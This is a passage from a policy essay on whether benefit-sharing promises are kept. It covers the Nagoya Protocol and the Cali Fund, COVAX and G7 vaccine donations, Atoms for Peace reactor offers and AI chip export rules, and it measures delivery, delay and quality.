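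The 2023 evaluators recommend planning for the next pandemic on the assumption that rich countries will serve themselves first. They would build a scheme mainly to serve the countries least able to buy vaccine alone, because including rich countries made COVAX more complicated and distracted it from that task. But leaving rich countries out would also mean losing their funding. In COVAX, the self-financing countries' money arrived first, paid for most of the initial Pfizer order and covered most of the running costs.

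## Has the Nagoya Protocol paid the countries it was meant to benefit?

COVAX fell short during an emergency, when governments were competing for the same doses. Countries rich in plants and microbes have waited since the 1990s for a share of what others earn from those resources. They have received little money, and an emergency can't explain the shortfall.

### Permits, contracts and checks

Before the 1990s, a company could generally take a plant from another country and owe nothing for the products it made from the plant. The Convention on Biological Diversity, which took effect in 1993, recognises that states have sovereign rights over their natural resources, so a country can require a company to get its consent and share the benefits.

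The Nagoya Protocol, in force since October 2014, added duties for countries where foreign genetic resources are researched. Each country must take measures to ensure that these researchers have the permit and contract required by the provider's law. It must also designate at least one checkpoint, such as a research funder or product regulator, to collect information about these permits and contracts.

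None of this ensures payment. The user's country has to check that a contract exists, but the provider has to find out for itself whether the user is keeping to it and, if not, may have to sue in a foreign court.

| Step | What should happen | How a user can avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the resource | The user gets it from a country that controls access | Use a specimen that left the country decades ago, or find the same species where no permit is necessary |
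| Consent | The user explains its purpose and obtains a permit | Apply as an academic researcher and pass the results to a company later |
| Terms | The user and provider agree on a share | Offer a share of net profit, which accountants can keep low |
| Checks | The user's country looks for the permit and contract | Work in the United States, which has joined neither treaty |
| Payment | The user pays as the product sells | Sell through another company, or wait to see if the provider can afford to sue |

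Some of these routes are legal. European Union law on the Protocol covers only material obtained from the providing country after October 2014, so it does not apply to seed that a European gene bank collected in 1980. A patent application might reveal what a company is using, but the Protocol does not require applicants to say where a resource came from. Governments adopted a separate treaty on disclosing this in 2024.

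### Ethiopia's teff

Teff is a gluten-free grain that Ethiopians bake into injera, their staple flatbread. In April 2005 two Ethiopian public bodies signed a ten-year agreement with Health and Performance Food International (HPFI), a small Dutch company that wanted to sell teff products in Europe. The contract predated the Nagoya Protocol but followed the Convention's rules, and admirers considered it one of the most advanced of its time.

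HPFI agreed to pay 30% of its net profit from selling seed of the Ethiopian varieties, and a licence fee for each hectare planted with them. It would also put 5% of its net profit, and at least €20,000 a year, into a fund for Ethiopian farming communities. It promised to involve Ethiopian scientists in its research.

The contract stopped HPFI from claiming ownership of teff's genetic resources. But the company had already applied for a patent on processing teff flour, and the European Patent Office granted it in 2007. The patent covered flour from grain that had ripened for some time after harvest, and products made from that flour.

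HPFI went bankrupt in 2009. Regine Andersen and Tone Winge, who investigated the agreement for Norway's Fridtjof Nansen Institute, found that Ethiopia had received €4,000 and a small research project that stopped early. If the €20,000 minimum was due from the first year, Ethiopia should have received about €80,000 by then, roughly twenty times what it was paid.

HPFI may have earned very little from teff, in which case a fairer share of its profit would not have helped Ethiopia much. The minimum payment was a sensible protection against low profits, but the company could not pay it once its money ran out. The patent survived the bankruptcy and passed to another firm linked to HPFI's directors, which had no contract with Ethiopia and could go on using it. After the new owner sued a Dutch bakery supplier for infringement, a court in The Hague struck down the Dutch patent in 2018 for lack of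 an inventive step.

### South Africa's rooibos

An agreement on rooibos, a South African shrub whose leaves make a red herbal tea, has paid much more. The San and Khoi peoples, who knew the plant long before Europeans traded it, began pressing for a share in 2010. A government-commissioned study supported their claim in 2014, and the industry signed an agreement with them in 2019. Processors pay a levy of 1.5% of the price they give farmers for the raw crop, and the San and Khoi split it equally. They received the first payment in 2022. It was R12.2 million (about $700,000), more than a hundred times what Ethiopia got from HPFI.

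Several things made the rooibos levy easier to collect. The shrub grows commercially in only one part of South Africa, and most of the crop passes through a few processors. The levy depends on the crop's price, so a processor cannot reduce it by reporting a low profit. Above all, South African law required the companies to have permits to trade in the plant, which gave the government leverage over them.

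But the rooibos case is little evidence of whether the Protocol works across borders, because the payers and the recipients live in the same country. South Africa's law also covers ordinary trade in the plant, while the Protocol covers only research on a resource's genetic or biochemical make-up and what results from that research. It would be much harder to make a foreign company pay if it studied rooibos leaves from a botanic garden in Europe.

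### Permits without much money

No one has a reliable total for what users have paid under the Protocol, partly because many contracts are confidential. Permits are easier to count. A permit becomes an internationally recognised certificate of compliance when a country registers it with the Convention's online clearing house. In November 2025 India's government counted 6,311 of these certificates worldwide, 3,561 of them Indian. Only 34 countries had issued any. A certificate shows that a user obtained permission, but not whether the country received anything in return.

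Sarah Laird, Rachel Wynberg and colleagues, who have long studied such agreements, argued in *Science* in 2020 that this approach had delivered few of the benefits its designers expected. It may have been too early to judge the Protocol's own contracts, since the Protocol only took effect in 2014 and a new drug often takes more than ten years to develop. That defence is weaker for the Convention, which had been in force for more than 26 years when they wrote.

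Crop breeders cross plants from many countries, and a separate contract with each country would be hard to manage. In 2001, governments adopted the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, which lets breeders obtain samples of 64 food and forage crops under one standard contract. A breeder who sells a new variety developed from these samples and restricts others from using it for further breeding must pay about 0.77% of the variety's sales into a common fund. If others can breed from the variety freely, payment is voluntary.

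Seed banks have sent out more than five million samples under this contract. The fund didn't receive its first payment from a user's sales until 2018, when the vegetable seed company Nunhems paid $119,083. Governments have provided nearly all the rest of the money. Some of the delay is because breeding is slow. But breeders can also avoid the obligation to pay by using their own collections or by protecting new varieties with plant breeders' rights, which leave others free to breed from them.

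Researchers complain that they are burdened by rules meant for companies. In a 2018 letter to *Science*, Prathapan and colleagues, with 172 co-signatories, wrote that national laws under the Convention were obstructing ordinary biodiversity research, such as the exchange of museum specimens. Most of the evidence is testimony of this kind or surveys of scientists, who may be more likely to report a refused permit than a smooth application. Still, Brazil found its own system of prior authorisation unworkable and replaced it in 2015 with online registration for most research.

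### Using the sequence without the sample

Digital sequence information is genetic sequence data, which people can use without access to the physical organism. Scientists usually put it in public databases. A company can download a gene from one, have a laboratory synthesise it and develop a product. The Protocol's permit rules apply to the physical sample. Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* explains that the link to benefit-sharing can be lost when a company uses the sequence instead, unless the original contract covers sequence data or the database identifies the sample's origin. Makers of recombinant flu vaccine can bypass WHO's contracts in a similar way.

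In 2019, Edward Hammond, a researcher who has written critically about such cases, reported that the American company Regeneron had developed an Ebola treatment using the genetic sequence of a virus from a patient in Guinea. A German institute held the virus and attached benefit-sharing conditions to it, but Regeneron worked from the published sequence, so it did not have to accept them.

Tracing each use would be very difficult. Asianet Newsable cites a study for the Convention which found that the three main linked databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, record 34 million downloads a year, and that only 16% of their sequences include a country of origin. Tracing also might not help poorer countries much. Amber Hartman Scholz and colleagues found in 2021 that about half the sequences with a known origin came from the United States, China, Canada and Japan. If companies paid by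 the sequence, much of the money would go to countries that already have strong biotechnology industries.

### The Cali Fund

Carbon Brief's *Revealed* reports that almost every country agreed in 2024 to set up the Cali Fund to try to close this loophole. Large companies in industries that rely on sequence data should pay into the fund, which opened in February 2025. They don't have to trace the sequences they use. Half of the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

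According to Hindustan Times' *Cali COP16 takeaways*, a company should contribute if its three-year averages exceed at least two of three thresholds, which are $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The suggested contribution is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. A hypothetical biotechnology company with $200 million in revenue and $10 million in profit would pay $100,000 based on profit or $200,000 based on revenue. Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) calculates that Moderna would have paid $30 million on its $30 billion of COVID-19 vaccine sales.

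But the agreed text says only that companies "should" contribute. Makowska Curran (2026), a working paper from the London School of Economics, identifies 21,690 eligible companies in 100 countries and estimates that they would pay $3.6 billion a year if all took part. With realistic voluntary participation, the estimate falls to about $0.9 billion.

The fund had received $7,085 by 20 October 2026, twenty months after it opened. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) lists $5,000 from Prozomix and $1,000 from TierraViva AI, both British, and $1,085 from the Belgian company E-BIOM. Two other companies had pledged another $3,571. By 10 November five small companies had paid a total of $10,588, about a thousandth of one per cent of the $1 billion that the fund's designers hoped to raise each year.

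That comparison is harsh, because no company had promised the $1 billion. The fund has received close to 100% of what companies did pledge, but, like the IAEA's high payment rate, that means little when the payers set the target. The American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks was the first to say it would contribute, but it had paid nothing when TierraViva AI made the first payment, according to Eco-Business' *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*.

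### What the Yerevan conference decided

The Convention's members met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17* reports that they confirmed the suggested rates of 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue but did not finish the fund's rules. They still have to settle which companies should pay, how to calculate contributions and how to distribute the money. They postponed these decisions until their next conference, which Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) says will be in Quito, Ecuador, in 2028.

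The conference president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, proposed a working group to prepare the missing rules. It would also have let the fund's steering committee pay out money before the 2028 conference, but only if the fund reached $150 million. The committee would then have used an interim formula:

- Half of the money would go to developing countries and those in economic transition. Of that half, 20% would be in equal shares, 10% would favour countries with lower incomes, and 70% would follow an index of each country's biodiversity.
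- The other half would go to the needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities identify, with 90% of it for those in developing and transition countries.

If 150 countries qualified, the equal shares of the first $150 million would come to $100,000 each. But at the rate it raised money in its first 21 months, the fund would need about 25,000 years to collect $150 million.

The draft was also meant to make paying more attractive. Companies want certificates to protect them from having to pay again under a country's own law. The president proposed issuing certificates on a transitional basis and asked governments what they would need to do to recognise them nationally. Until governments recognise the certificates, a company that pays cannot be sure it won't have to pay again.

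### Why companies do not pay

According to an AFP report in The Straits Times, the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations, the industry's lobby group, objected that the fund overlaps with existing law and rests on false assumptions about how companies use sequence data to find medicines. The second objection has some merit, because a contribution based on a company's overall profit does not depend on whether sequence data helped to create one of its products or all of them. The president's draft included a request for views on linking payments to particular products and services, which could meet this objection but might bring back the problem of tracing.

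In Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity*, An Lambrechts of Greenpeace International accused large corporations of doing all they could to keep the fund voluntary and then to stop it from working. The companies had an interest in both, but unclear rules and ordinary reluctance to pay would be enough to explain why the fund is almost empty.

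The cost is probably not what deters them. UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target*, relaying The Guardian, cites an estimate by Zero Carbon Analytics that the 15 largest drug companies could have paid $756 million on their 2025 results. Their combined profit was about $161 billion, so the contribution would have taken less than half of one per cent of it. (Since 1% of that profit would be $1.6 billion, the estimate probably uses revenue for most of them.)

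A drug company could pay the Cali Fund without giving up any sequence data or putting a patient at risk, unlike a government that exported vaccine in 2021. Companies hold back in ordinary times because they face no consequences for it. In the AFP report that The Straits Times carried, Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a Paris think tank, said that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. An adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had a law to encourage contributions or was discussing one.

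An unpaid royalty is also much easier to overlook than a missing vaccine. A country may never learn that its microbe led to a profitable enzyme, and if the sequence is already online, the country cannot pressure the company by refusing to provide another sample.

Landry cautions that the small sum collected so far does not show whether the fund will succeed, since governments could still create stronger incentives. The small companies that have paid evidently see some value in the fund. Oldham, who runs TierraViva AI, wrote in a letter accompanying its contribution that companies had no other transparent international way to pay. Wageningen University & Research's *Cali Fund launched company contributions welcome* reports that Susana Muhamad, who chaired the 2024 conference, stressed at the launch that the fund was not philanthropy. But when no law or contract requires a company to contribute,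 its payment is hard to distinguish from a donation.

### Training instead of royalties

Many people who work on these agreements regard training, equipment, shared data and co-authorship, rather than money, as the real return, because these benefits can arrive at the start of a project and do not require a successful product. The Protocol lists them alongside royalties, and the 2024 decision says all users of sequence data should share benefits of this kind.

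Panama offers some support for this view. From the late 1990s, a project with US government money searched its forests for possible drugs and did much of the laboratory work in Panama rather than abroad. Thomas Kursar and colleagues, who helped run the project and so had reason to present it favourably, reported in 2006 that it had trained many young Panamanian scientists and equipped local laboratories, but had not yet produced a drug. Because the money came from public research grants, the project is better evidence for scientific aid than for companies sharing what they earn.

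Promises of training can go unmet as easily as promises of royalties, as happened when Ethiopia's joint research on teff stopped early. They are also harder to enforce, because a contract can specify a percentage of sales more exactly than it can specify a useful collaboration.

The best-known early agreement had mixed results. In 1991 the American drug company Merck agreed to pay Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute, a private non-profit, about $1.1 million in cash and equipment for samples of plants, insects and microbes, plus royalties on any drug developed from them. No drug came from the samples, but the institute trained rural Costa Ricans to collect and identify species and built up a collection of more than three million specimens. When the institute ran into financial trouble in the 2010s, the state took over the collection, which is now in the national museum.

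## How large is the gap once lateness and quality are counted?

The IAEA reports the money its members pay in, COVAX reported doses shipped, and governments count permits under the Nagoya Protocol. None of these totals shows how many people benefited, or when. Donors and their critics can therefore accurately describe the same record with very different percentages.

### From announcement to use

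A promised good usually passes through six stages before anyone benefits from it. COVAX's figures for 2021 show how the quantity can shrink along the way.

| Stage | What has happened | COVAX |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The holder or organiser has stated a goal | 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 |
| Legally committed | A contract covers the goods | 370 million doses at the start of the year |
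| Funded | Someone has paid | $8.2 billion of the $10.1 billion pledged for subsidised countries |
| Shipped | The goods have left the supplier | 957 million doses |
| Received | The recipient has the goods | 910 million doses |
| Used | People have benefited | No total exists |

The count of 910 million comes from *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity* (de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng, 2022), which used UNICEF's data. Some of the other 47 million doses were probably in transit at the end of the year, though the two counts may also differ in method. The last stage has no total because national vaccination records generally don't separate COVAX's doses from others.

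The delivery ratio is the amount delivered by a given date divided by the amount promised for that date. COVAX promised 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Its ratio at that date was 48% if we count doses shipped and 46% if we count doses received.

This ratio doesn't measure how long recipients waited. To account for lateness, we can add up, month by month, the difference between what the holder had promised by then and what it had delivered, which gives a total in unit-months. For example, if 100 doses due in March arrive in September, the recipient has lost 600 dose-months. Dividing the total by P gives the average delay per promised unit, if everything eventually arrives.

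The usable ratio corrects for quality by multiplying D(t) by u, the fraction of the delivered goods that recipients can use. If a country receives 80 of 100 promised doses, and a quarter of the 80 expire before a clinic can give them, its delivery ratio is 80% but its usable ratio is 60%.

### COVAX in dose-months

COVAX's ratio was about one half at the end of 2021 and close to one when it shut down at the end of 2023, so a critic writing in January 2022 and a defender two years later could each support their case with an accurate figure.

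Correcting for lateness requires a delivery schedule, but Gavi's terms gave only an end date, so we assume that COVAX promised 200 million doses a month from March to December 2021. It shipped about 38 million by early April, 330 million by early October and 957 million by the end of the year. The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* puts the total at more than 1.7 billion by September 2022. In the calculation below, we assume that doses shipped at a steady rate between these dates, and we round the final total of almost 2 billion up to 2 billion.

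| Period | Average shortfall | Months | Dose-months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2021 | 695 million | 10 | 6.9 billion |
| January to September 2022 | 672 million | 9 | 6.0 billion |
| October 2022 to December 2023 | 150 million | 15 | 2.3 billion |
| Total | | 34 | 15.2 billion |

On this steady monthly schedule, the promised doses were an average of 7.6 months late. The schedule is somewhat harsh, because COVAX always expected its largest deliveries late in the year. If no dose was due until 31 December 2021, only the delay in 2022 and 2023 counts, and the average falls to about four months.

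A dose-month lost in 2021 also did more harm than one lost in 2023, because in 2021 vaccine was scarce and few people in poor countries had any protection. RTI International reports that COVAX moved into surplus in 2022 and renegotiated orders with manufacturers to avoid waste. By then some recipients did not want the missing doses, so losing the last 2.3 billion dose-months probably did little harm. COVAX had promised the doses for 2021 because countries needed them then, so the ratio of nearly one at the end of 2023 overstates how well it did.

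### The G7's 870 million doses

Donations became COVAX's main source of vaccine in 2021, supplying 543 million of the 910 million doses it delivered. The best-known pledge came from the Group of Seven (G7), whose members are seven rich democracies and the European Union. Health Policy Watch reported that 42% of people in the G7 had received a first dose by the end of May 2021, compared with less than 1% in low-income countries.

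At their summit in Cornwall that June, the leaders of the G7 (2021) promised to share at least 870 million doses directly over the next year, and aimed to deliver at least half by the end of 2021. They also announced a total of more than two billion doses, but over half of that was the "dose equivalent" of $8.6 billion they had committed to vaccines since the pandemic began, and COVAX would still have to find doses to buy. The leaders said they had pledged a billion doses since February, but at most 700 million of those were new, according to Bloomberg News' *The G-7’s 1 Billion Pledge for New Vaccine Doses Comes Up Short*.

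A year later, the G7 declared that it had exceeded the pledge by making 1.175 billion doses available. Ravelo's *Health, COVID-19 take a 'back seat' at G-7, experts say* (2022) reported that millions of confirmed donations had still not reached recipients in March, the latest month with data. The charity Oxfam's *Latest data suggests rich countries are likely to have already secured majority* found that donors had delivered 49% of what they promised. The anti-poverty group ONE Campaign's *G7 Report Card June 2022* (2022) counted 850 million doses delivered out of more than 1.6 billion.

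| Doses counted in June 2022 | Promise used | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.175 billion made available (G7) | 870 million | 135% |
| 884 million delivered by the seven countries (added up from Oxfam's figures) | 870 million | 102% |
| 850 million delivered (ONE Campaign) | More than 1.6 billion | 53% or less |
| 1.039 billion delivered, including other European donors (Oxfam) | 2.11 billion | 49% |

The second row is the fairest test of the original pledge, because it counts only delivered doses and uses the amount promised for that date. By that measure, the G7 countries just about kept it. They probably also met their interim goal of 435 million doses, because the United States and Germany together delivered about 404 million in 2021, and French and British doses would have made up the rest.

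Oxfam's denominator of 2.11 billion doses includes later, larger pledges, and about 1.25 billion of the doses were not due until the end of 2022. But it also includes 800 million doses that European countries and Britain had promised by the middle of that year. About three weeks before that deadline, they had delivered 54% of them. American donations made up more than three-fifths of the seven countries' deliveries, so a large shortfall elsewhere was less visible in the combined total.

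Some official statements counted doses that had not yet reached anyone. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office told Parliament that the G7 had donated 770 million doses by the end of 2021. UNICEF recorded 776 million doses delivered by all donors, 12% of them from China, so the ministry's figure almost certainly included doses still on their way. The ministry also said that Britain had met its goal of donating 30 million doses that year. Recipient countries had received 23.3 million, or 78% of the goal, and COVAX had another 7.5 million that it still had to allocate and ship.

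Critics can make the opposite mistake and judge a pledge before it is due. In a passage on broken promises, de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng report that by the end of 2021 the United States had delivered 43% of its pledge, France 37%, Canada 31% and Britain 22%, but part of each pledge was due only in 2022. Britain's record looks worse when judged against its deadline. By 9 June 2022 it had delivered 39% of its 100 million doses, and the rest were due that month.

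A scorecard can miss such differences. The G7 Research Group's *2021 G7 Cornwall Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2022), from the University of Toronto, scored members' compliance with the pledge of 870 million doses at 88%, with Britain and Italy only partly compliant. The *2021 G7 Cornwall Summit Final Compliance Report* (Kieffer and Regimbal, 2022) gave every member full marks in June. Its three-point scale, based on public information about each member's actions, cannot distinguish a country that sent all its doses from one that sent some and promised more.

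Deadlines can also shift. The German Federal Foreign Office later described the 870 million doses as due by the end of 2022, six months after the date in the original pledge.

### Late by design

On the day of the pledge, Gavi (2021) said that COVAX's vaccine shortage would be worst between July and September. An independent panel on the pandemic had asked rich countries to donate a billion doses by 1 September, but COVAX had shipped 99 million donated doses by the end of August, according to *COVID-19 vaccine donations didn't hit panel recommendation of 1B doses* (Ravelo, 2021). *Dose of Reality*, which Malpani and Maitland wrote for a coalition of campaign groups, found that donors had delivered 261 million doses by 12 October, or 14% of the 1.8 billion they had promised by then.

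More than half of that year's donations to COVAX arrived in the last six weeks of the year. This was compatible with the G7's pledge, which set no target before December. The lateness correction would record little or no loss, because it compares deliveries with the promised schedule, which the holders set themselves. It should be read alongside the date when recipients needed the goods.

Donors mostly waited until they had offered two doses to all their own adults. Britain's government assured its citizens that the country did not need the donated doses for its own vaccination campaign. Contract terms, as well as reluctance, delayed donations. The American government had agreed in its contracts with four manufacturers not to use their vaccines outside the United States, and had to renegotiate before it could donate any. Talks between the EU and Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson over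 the terms of donations took six months or longer. One difficulty was who would pay if a vaccine harmed someone. COVAX offered a compensation scheme, but it covered only doses that came straight from the factory, so a donor with vaccine in its own warehouse had a reason to give it directly to another country rather than through COVAX.

### Short-dated and earmarked doses

COVAX published its rules for donors in December 2020. They said doses should come early, in large and predictable quantities, directly from the manufacturer, and without conditions on who received them. A year later, COVAX said most donations had come with little notice and a short shelf life. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said two-thirds of donated doses had less than three months left before they expired.

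Three months is enough for a country with spare refrigerators and trained staff, but not for one that has to arrange both after learning what will arrive. The World Bank's president, David Malpass, said unpredictable donations made it hard even to have the right needles ready.

Some countries therefore turned doses away. In January 2022 Etleva Kadilli, who ran UNICEF's supply division, told the European Parliament that poorer countries had rejected more than 100 million doses in December alone, mainly because they were close to expiry. COVAX could offer rejected doses to other countries, so they were not necessarily wasted. Nigeria publicly destroyed more than a million expired doses in December.

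No complete count of expired doses exists, so u can only be estimated. Suppose that two-thirds of the 543 million doses donated through COVAX in 2021, or 362 million, had a short shelf life. If a tenth of those expired unused, u for all of COVAX's deliveries would be 96%, and its usable ratio would fall from 46% to 44%. If half expired, u would be 80% and the usable ratio 36%. Recipients could have lost many doses to waste, but even in the pessimistic case the loss is far smaller than the billion or so doses that COVAX had not delivered.

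Vaccines also expired in rich countries. Malpani and Maitland cited October forecasts that 100 million to 241 million doses could go unused and expire in G7 countries in 2021, though later donations may have saved some of them.

Earmarking, where the donor names who should receive the doses, is harder to include in u, because an earmarked dose protects its recipient as well as any other dose, and the harm falls on countries that needed the dose more. A report in The Lancet, based on Gavi's figures, found that donors had earmarked 75% of the doses donated to COVAX by October 2021. From this, de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng estimate that more than 42% of COVAX's total supply may have been earmarked. They note that some earmarks were broad, such as those requiring only that doses go to the subsidised countries, which was COVAX's priority anyway.

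Some donors seem to have earmarked their doses for particular countries or regions. Until mid-November, all of Spain's 8.1 million doses through COVAX went to Latin America. New Zealand's went to six Pacific nations and Indonesia. The independent experts who reviewed COVAX's allocations asked donors to stop earmarking, and encouraged COVAX to compensate by sending other doses to countries that had missed out. Nobody outside COVAX can check whether it did so, because it did not publish the earmarks.

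### Do holders share what they no longer need?

Critics called the donated vaccines "leftovers". The timing of the donations largely supports them, but the largest donor, the United States, is a partial exception. The government bought most of the doses it donated new from Pfizer for COVAX, rather than drawing on surplus, and they were the same vaccine that Americans were using. But it bought them only once the country had plenty for itself and demand there was levelling off, and it kept the legal power to divert them back home in a crisis.

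Other countries shared earlier. India exported vaccine until March 2021, before most Indians had received a dose. China exported about a third of the vaccine it made in 2021, though it sold most of those doses rather than donating them. Holders also kept vaccine they could not use. In early 2021, the United States stockpiled AstraZeneca's vaccine, which its regulator had not approved.

The early nuclear offers don't fit the leftovers theory well either. In 1955 the United States showed a working research reactor at a UN conference in Geneva, and Switzerland bought it. The design was only about five years old. The two American reactors at Tarapur in India entered commercial service in autumn 1969, within weeks of Oyster Creek in New Jersey, one of the first large commercial reactors in the United States. India was buying a current product, though a smaller version.

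Suppliers held back capability that could help to make a bomb. The first American agreements for research reactors limited the fuel to 20% enrichment, compared with about 90% for weapons. The United States later exported weapon-grade fuel for such reactors, then began replacing it with safer fuel in 1978.

Even a modern research reactor may deliver little of what a recipient hoped for. In 1994 Ghana started up a Chinese-built reactor, supplied through an IAEA project, that produces 30 kilowatts of heat, about a hundred-thousandth of the heat from a large power reactor. It is useful for analysing samples and training scientists, so it would fulfil a promise to share nuclear science, but it supplies none of the electricity promised in Eisenhower's speech.

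American export rules for AI chips depend more closely on the age of the technology. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of Nvidia's leading chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and a year later the government restricted those too. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States did not sell China its best, second-best or even third-best chips. That December, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the older H200 but not the newer Blackwell chips.

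These were sales to a rival, and nobody had pledged to share the chips. They show what a holder may do when it wants both some trade and to stay ahead. A trusted customer can get newer equipment. In November 2025 the American government approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

AI companies have shared both older models and their newest ones. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's company, published the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of Grok 2.5, a month after launching the much newer Grok 4. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, then its strongest reasoning model, on the day the model launched in January 2025. DeepSeek was trying to win users from better-known rivals, so it stood to gain from giving away its newest work.

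In 2022, countries also began to differ in which generation of vaccine they received. Oxfam reported that 55% of new mRNA vaccines aimed at the Omicron variant would probably go to high-income countries, far more than their share of the world's population. This projection assumed the new vaccines would be distributed like earlier supplies, so it is only weak evidence that rich countries were keeping the better product.

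The cases suggest that holders tend to share after meeting their own needs and hold back the newest version when it gives them a military or commercial advantage. This practice makes quality harder to measure for AI than for vaccines. An older vaccine can still protect the person who gets it, whatever others receive. An older AI system may still help a doctor but be nearly useless to a government negotiating with one that has the latest system. A holder that promised "access" could supply last year's system to everyone on time, achieve a delivery ratio of 100%, and keep most of its advantage.

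### The bargains compared

The ratios in the table below can't be used to rank the cases, because P was set differently in each. Donors help to set the IAEA's target, COVAX set its own, and the companies expected to pay the Cali Fund never agreed to the figure its designers hoped for. The table gives no ratio for promises without an amount or date.

| Promise | Delivery ratio | Delay | Quality | What cannot be measured |
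|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA technical cooperation: €96 million target for 2024 | 95% | Projects often run late; no average | Mostly training, expert advice and equipment | Unmet need outside approved projects; long-term results |
| American fuel for Tarapur until 1993 | No yearly totals; France took over supply | About two years for an application filed in 1978 | Usable fuel, with disputes over spare parts | Electricity lost through uncertainty |
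| 2009 flu vaccine: aim of 300 million doses | 26% by October 2010 | No dates promised; many doses came after the peak | Lower value once the pandemic had eased | Demand if doses had come sooner |
| PIP Framework: about 11% of future pandemic vaccine | None yet | None yet | Unknown until a pandemic | Whether governments will allow exports |
| COVAX: 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 | 48%; nearly 100% by the end of 2023 | Average of four to eight months, depending on the schedule | Many short-dated doses | Doses expired or used |
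| G7: 870 million doses by June 2022 | About 102% | Little against the pledge; late for recipients | Many donors earmarked doses | Share of donated doses wasted |
| Ethiopia's teff contract: at least €20,000 a year | About 5% by 2009 | Remainder never paid | Joint research stopped early | The company's true earnings from teff |
| Other contracts under the Nagoya Protocol | No total | Often unknown | Ranges from royalties to training | Confidential terms; use of sequence data |
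| Cali Fund: hope of $1 billion a year | No ratio, since companies promised almost nothing | No binding dates | Cash, with rules for distribution unfinished | What companies earn from sequence data |

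## Does sharing for political influence make it more reliable?

Many of the holders described so far shared partly to gain allies, raw materials or a better reputation. Such motives might make a promise more reliable, because a government that shares to win allies has to keep delivering to keep them. But the same government can stop when relations worsen or a more useful ally appears. The history of reactors, vaccines and AI gives some support to both claims.

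### Reactors for friends

In 1947 the United States began supplying foreign scientists with radioisotopes, radioactive materials for research and medicine. According to Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, requests had to go through the State Department, and the laboratory had to report every six months and admit visiting scientists of any nationality. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, successfully opposed a small shipment to the University of Helsinki because he feared it might fall into Soviet hands. By 1951 Britain and Canada were offering isotopes on much easier terms. Krige gives the loss of the US monopoly as one important reason why Atoms for Peace went further and offered reactors.

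Rivalry with the Soviet Union also made the offer larger. Eisenhower's aides suggested contributing an amount of nuclear material that the United States could spare but the Soviet Union would struggle to match. In 1955 his National Security Council expected the Soviet Union to use atomic energy to win over countries that had not taken sides.

The Soviet Union began exporting nuclear technology only after Eisenhower's speech, according to Miller and Volpe's 2022 article *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*. It then tried to outbid the Americans by asking for fewer safeguards. It helped its Warsaw Pact allies as well as China, Yugoslavia and Egypt, and by 1960 it was building power reactors in Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Colgan and Miller (2019), in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, identify outbidding as one of three ways each superpower influenced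 the other's bloc, along with shaming the rival and, later, cooperating with it.

The United States had negotiated two dozen research agreements by August 1955 and 39 by 1961. Krige shows that it chose partners for their military ties or their uranium. Turkey, Greece and Portugal belonged to NATO, while Belgium, Argentina and Brazil were major suppliers of uranium. Spain under Franco had signed a military agreement with Washington, and South Africa under apartheid had uranium in its gold mines.

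Rivalry can therefore increase the total that holders share while leaving some countries with less. Suppose a supplier offers 100 training places a year and distributes them by need, and a poor country with no uranium or military bases gets ten. A rival appears, and the supplier doubles its offer to 200 places but gives most of them to countries it wants to win over. If the poor country's share falls from 10% to 3%, it gets six places instead of ten. Someone who counted only the total number of reactors or training places would consider this a success.

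In *The Wretched Atom*, Hamblin (2021) argues that the promise of atomic plenty began as American propaganda and that other governments adopted it for their own purposes, sometimes to hide a bomb programme. He told Rorotoko that every American president from Truman onwards used the peaceful atom to gain leverage over other countries' weapons programmes and to secure uranium and oil. According to a review of his book in Strategic Visions, an IAEA board seat meant to represent African and Asian countries went to South Africa, then under white minority rule. This history does more to explain who benefited than whether suppliers kept their promises, because a supplier that wants leverage has to deliver something first.

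The Soviet Union's help to China shows how abruptly such sharing can end. After the two governments fell out, the Soviet Union recalled its experts in 1960 and left projects unfinished. According to Miller and Volpe, it also exported relatively little nuclear technology for about a decade while it reconsidered its policy, because China had used Soviet aid to develop nuclear weapons. China's actions therefore reduced the help other countries could expect from the Soviet Union.

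### When the competition eased

Relations between the superpowers improved in the 1970s, and both joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States supplied 86% of the non-communist world's reactor exports in 1970–73 and 39% in 1978–80. President Nixon offered reactors to Egypt and Israel in 1974, but neither sale went ahead under the stricter American export rules.

A political motive can make a president more reliable without doing the same for the legislature. Miller and Volpe find that the White House still wanted to export reactors for political reasons after the United States had less need to compete. But it was losing control of the decision to Congress, which worried about proliferation after India's nuclear test. Environmental lawsuits and then the Three Mile Island accident also weakened the industry at home. When rivalry returned after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter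 only narrowly got the fuel for Tarapur through Congress.

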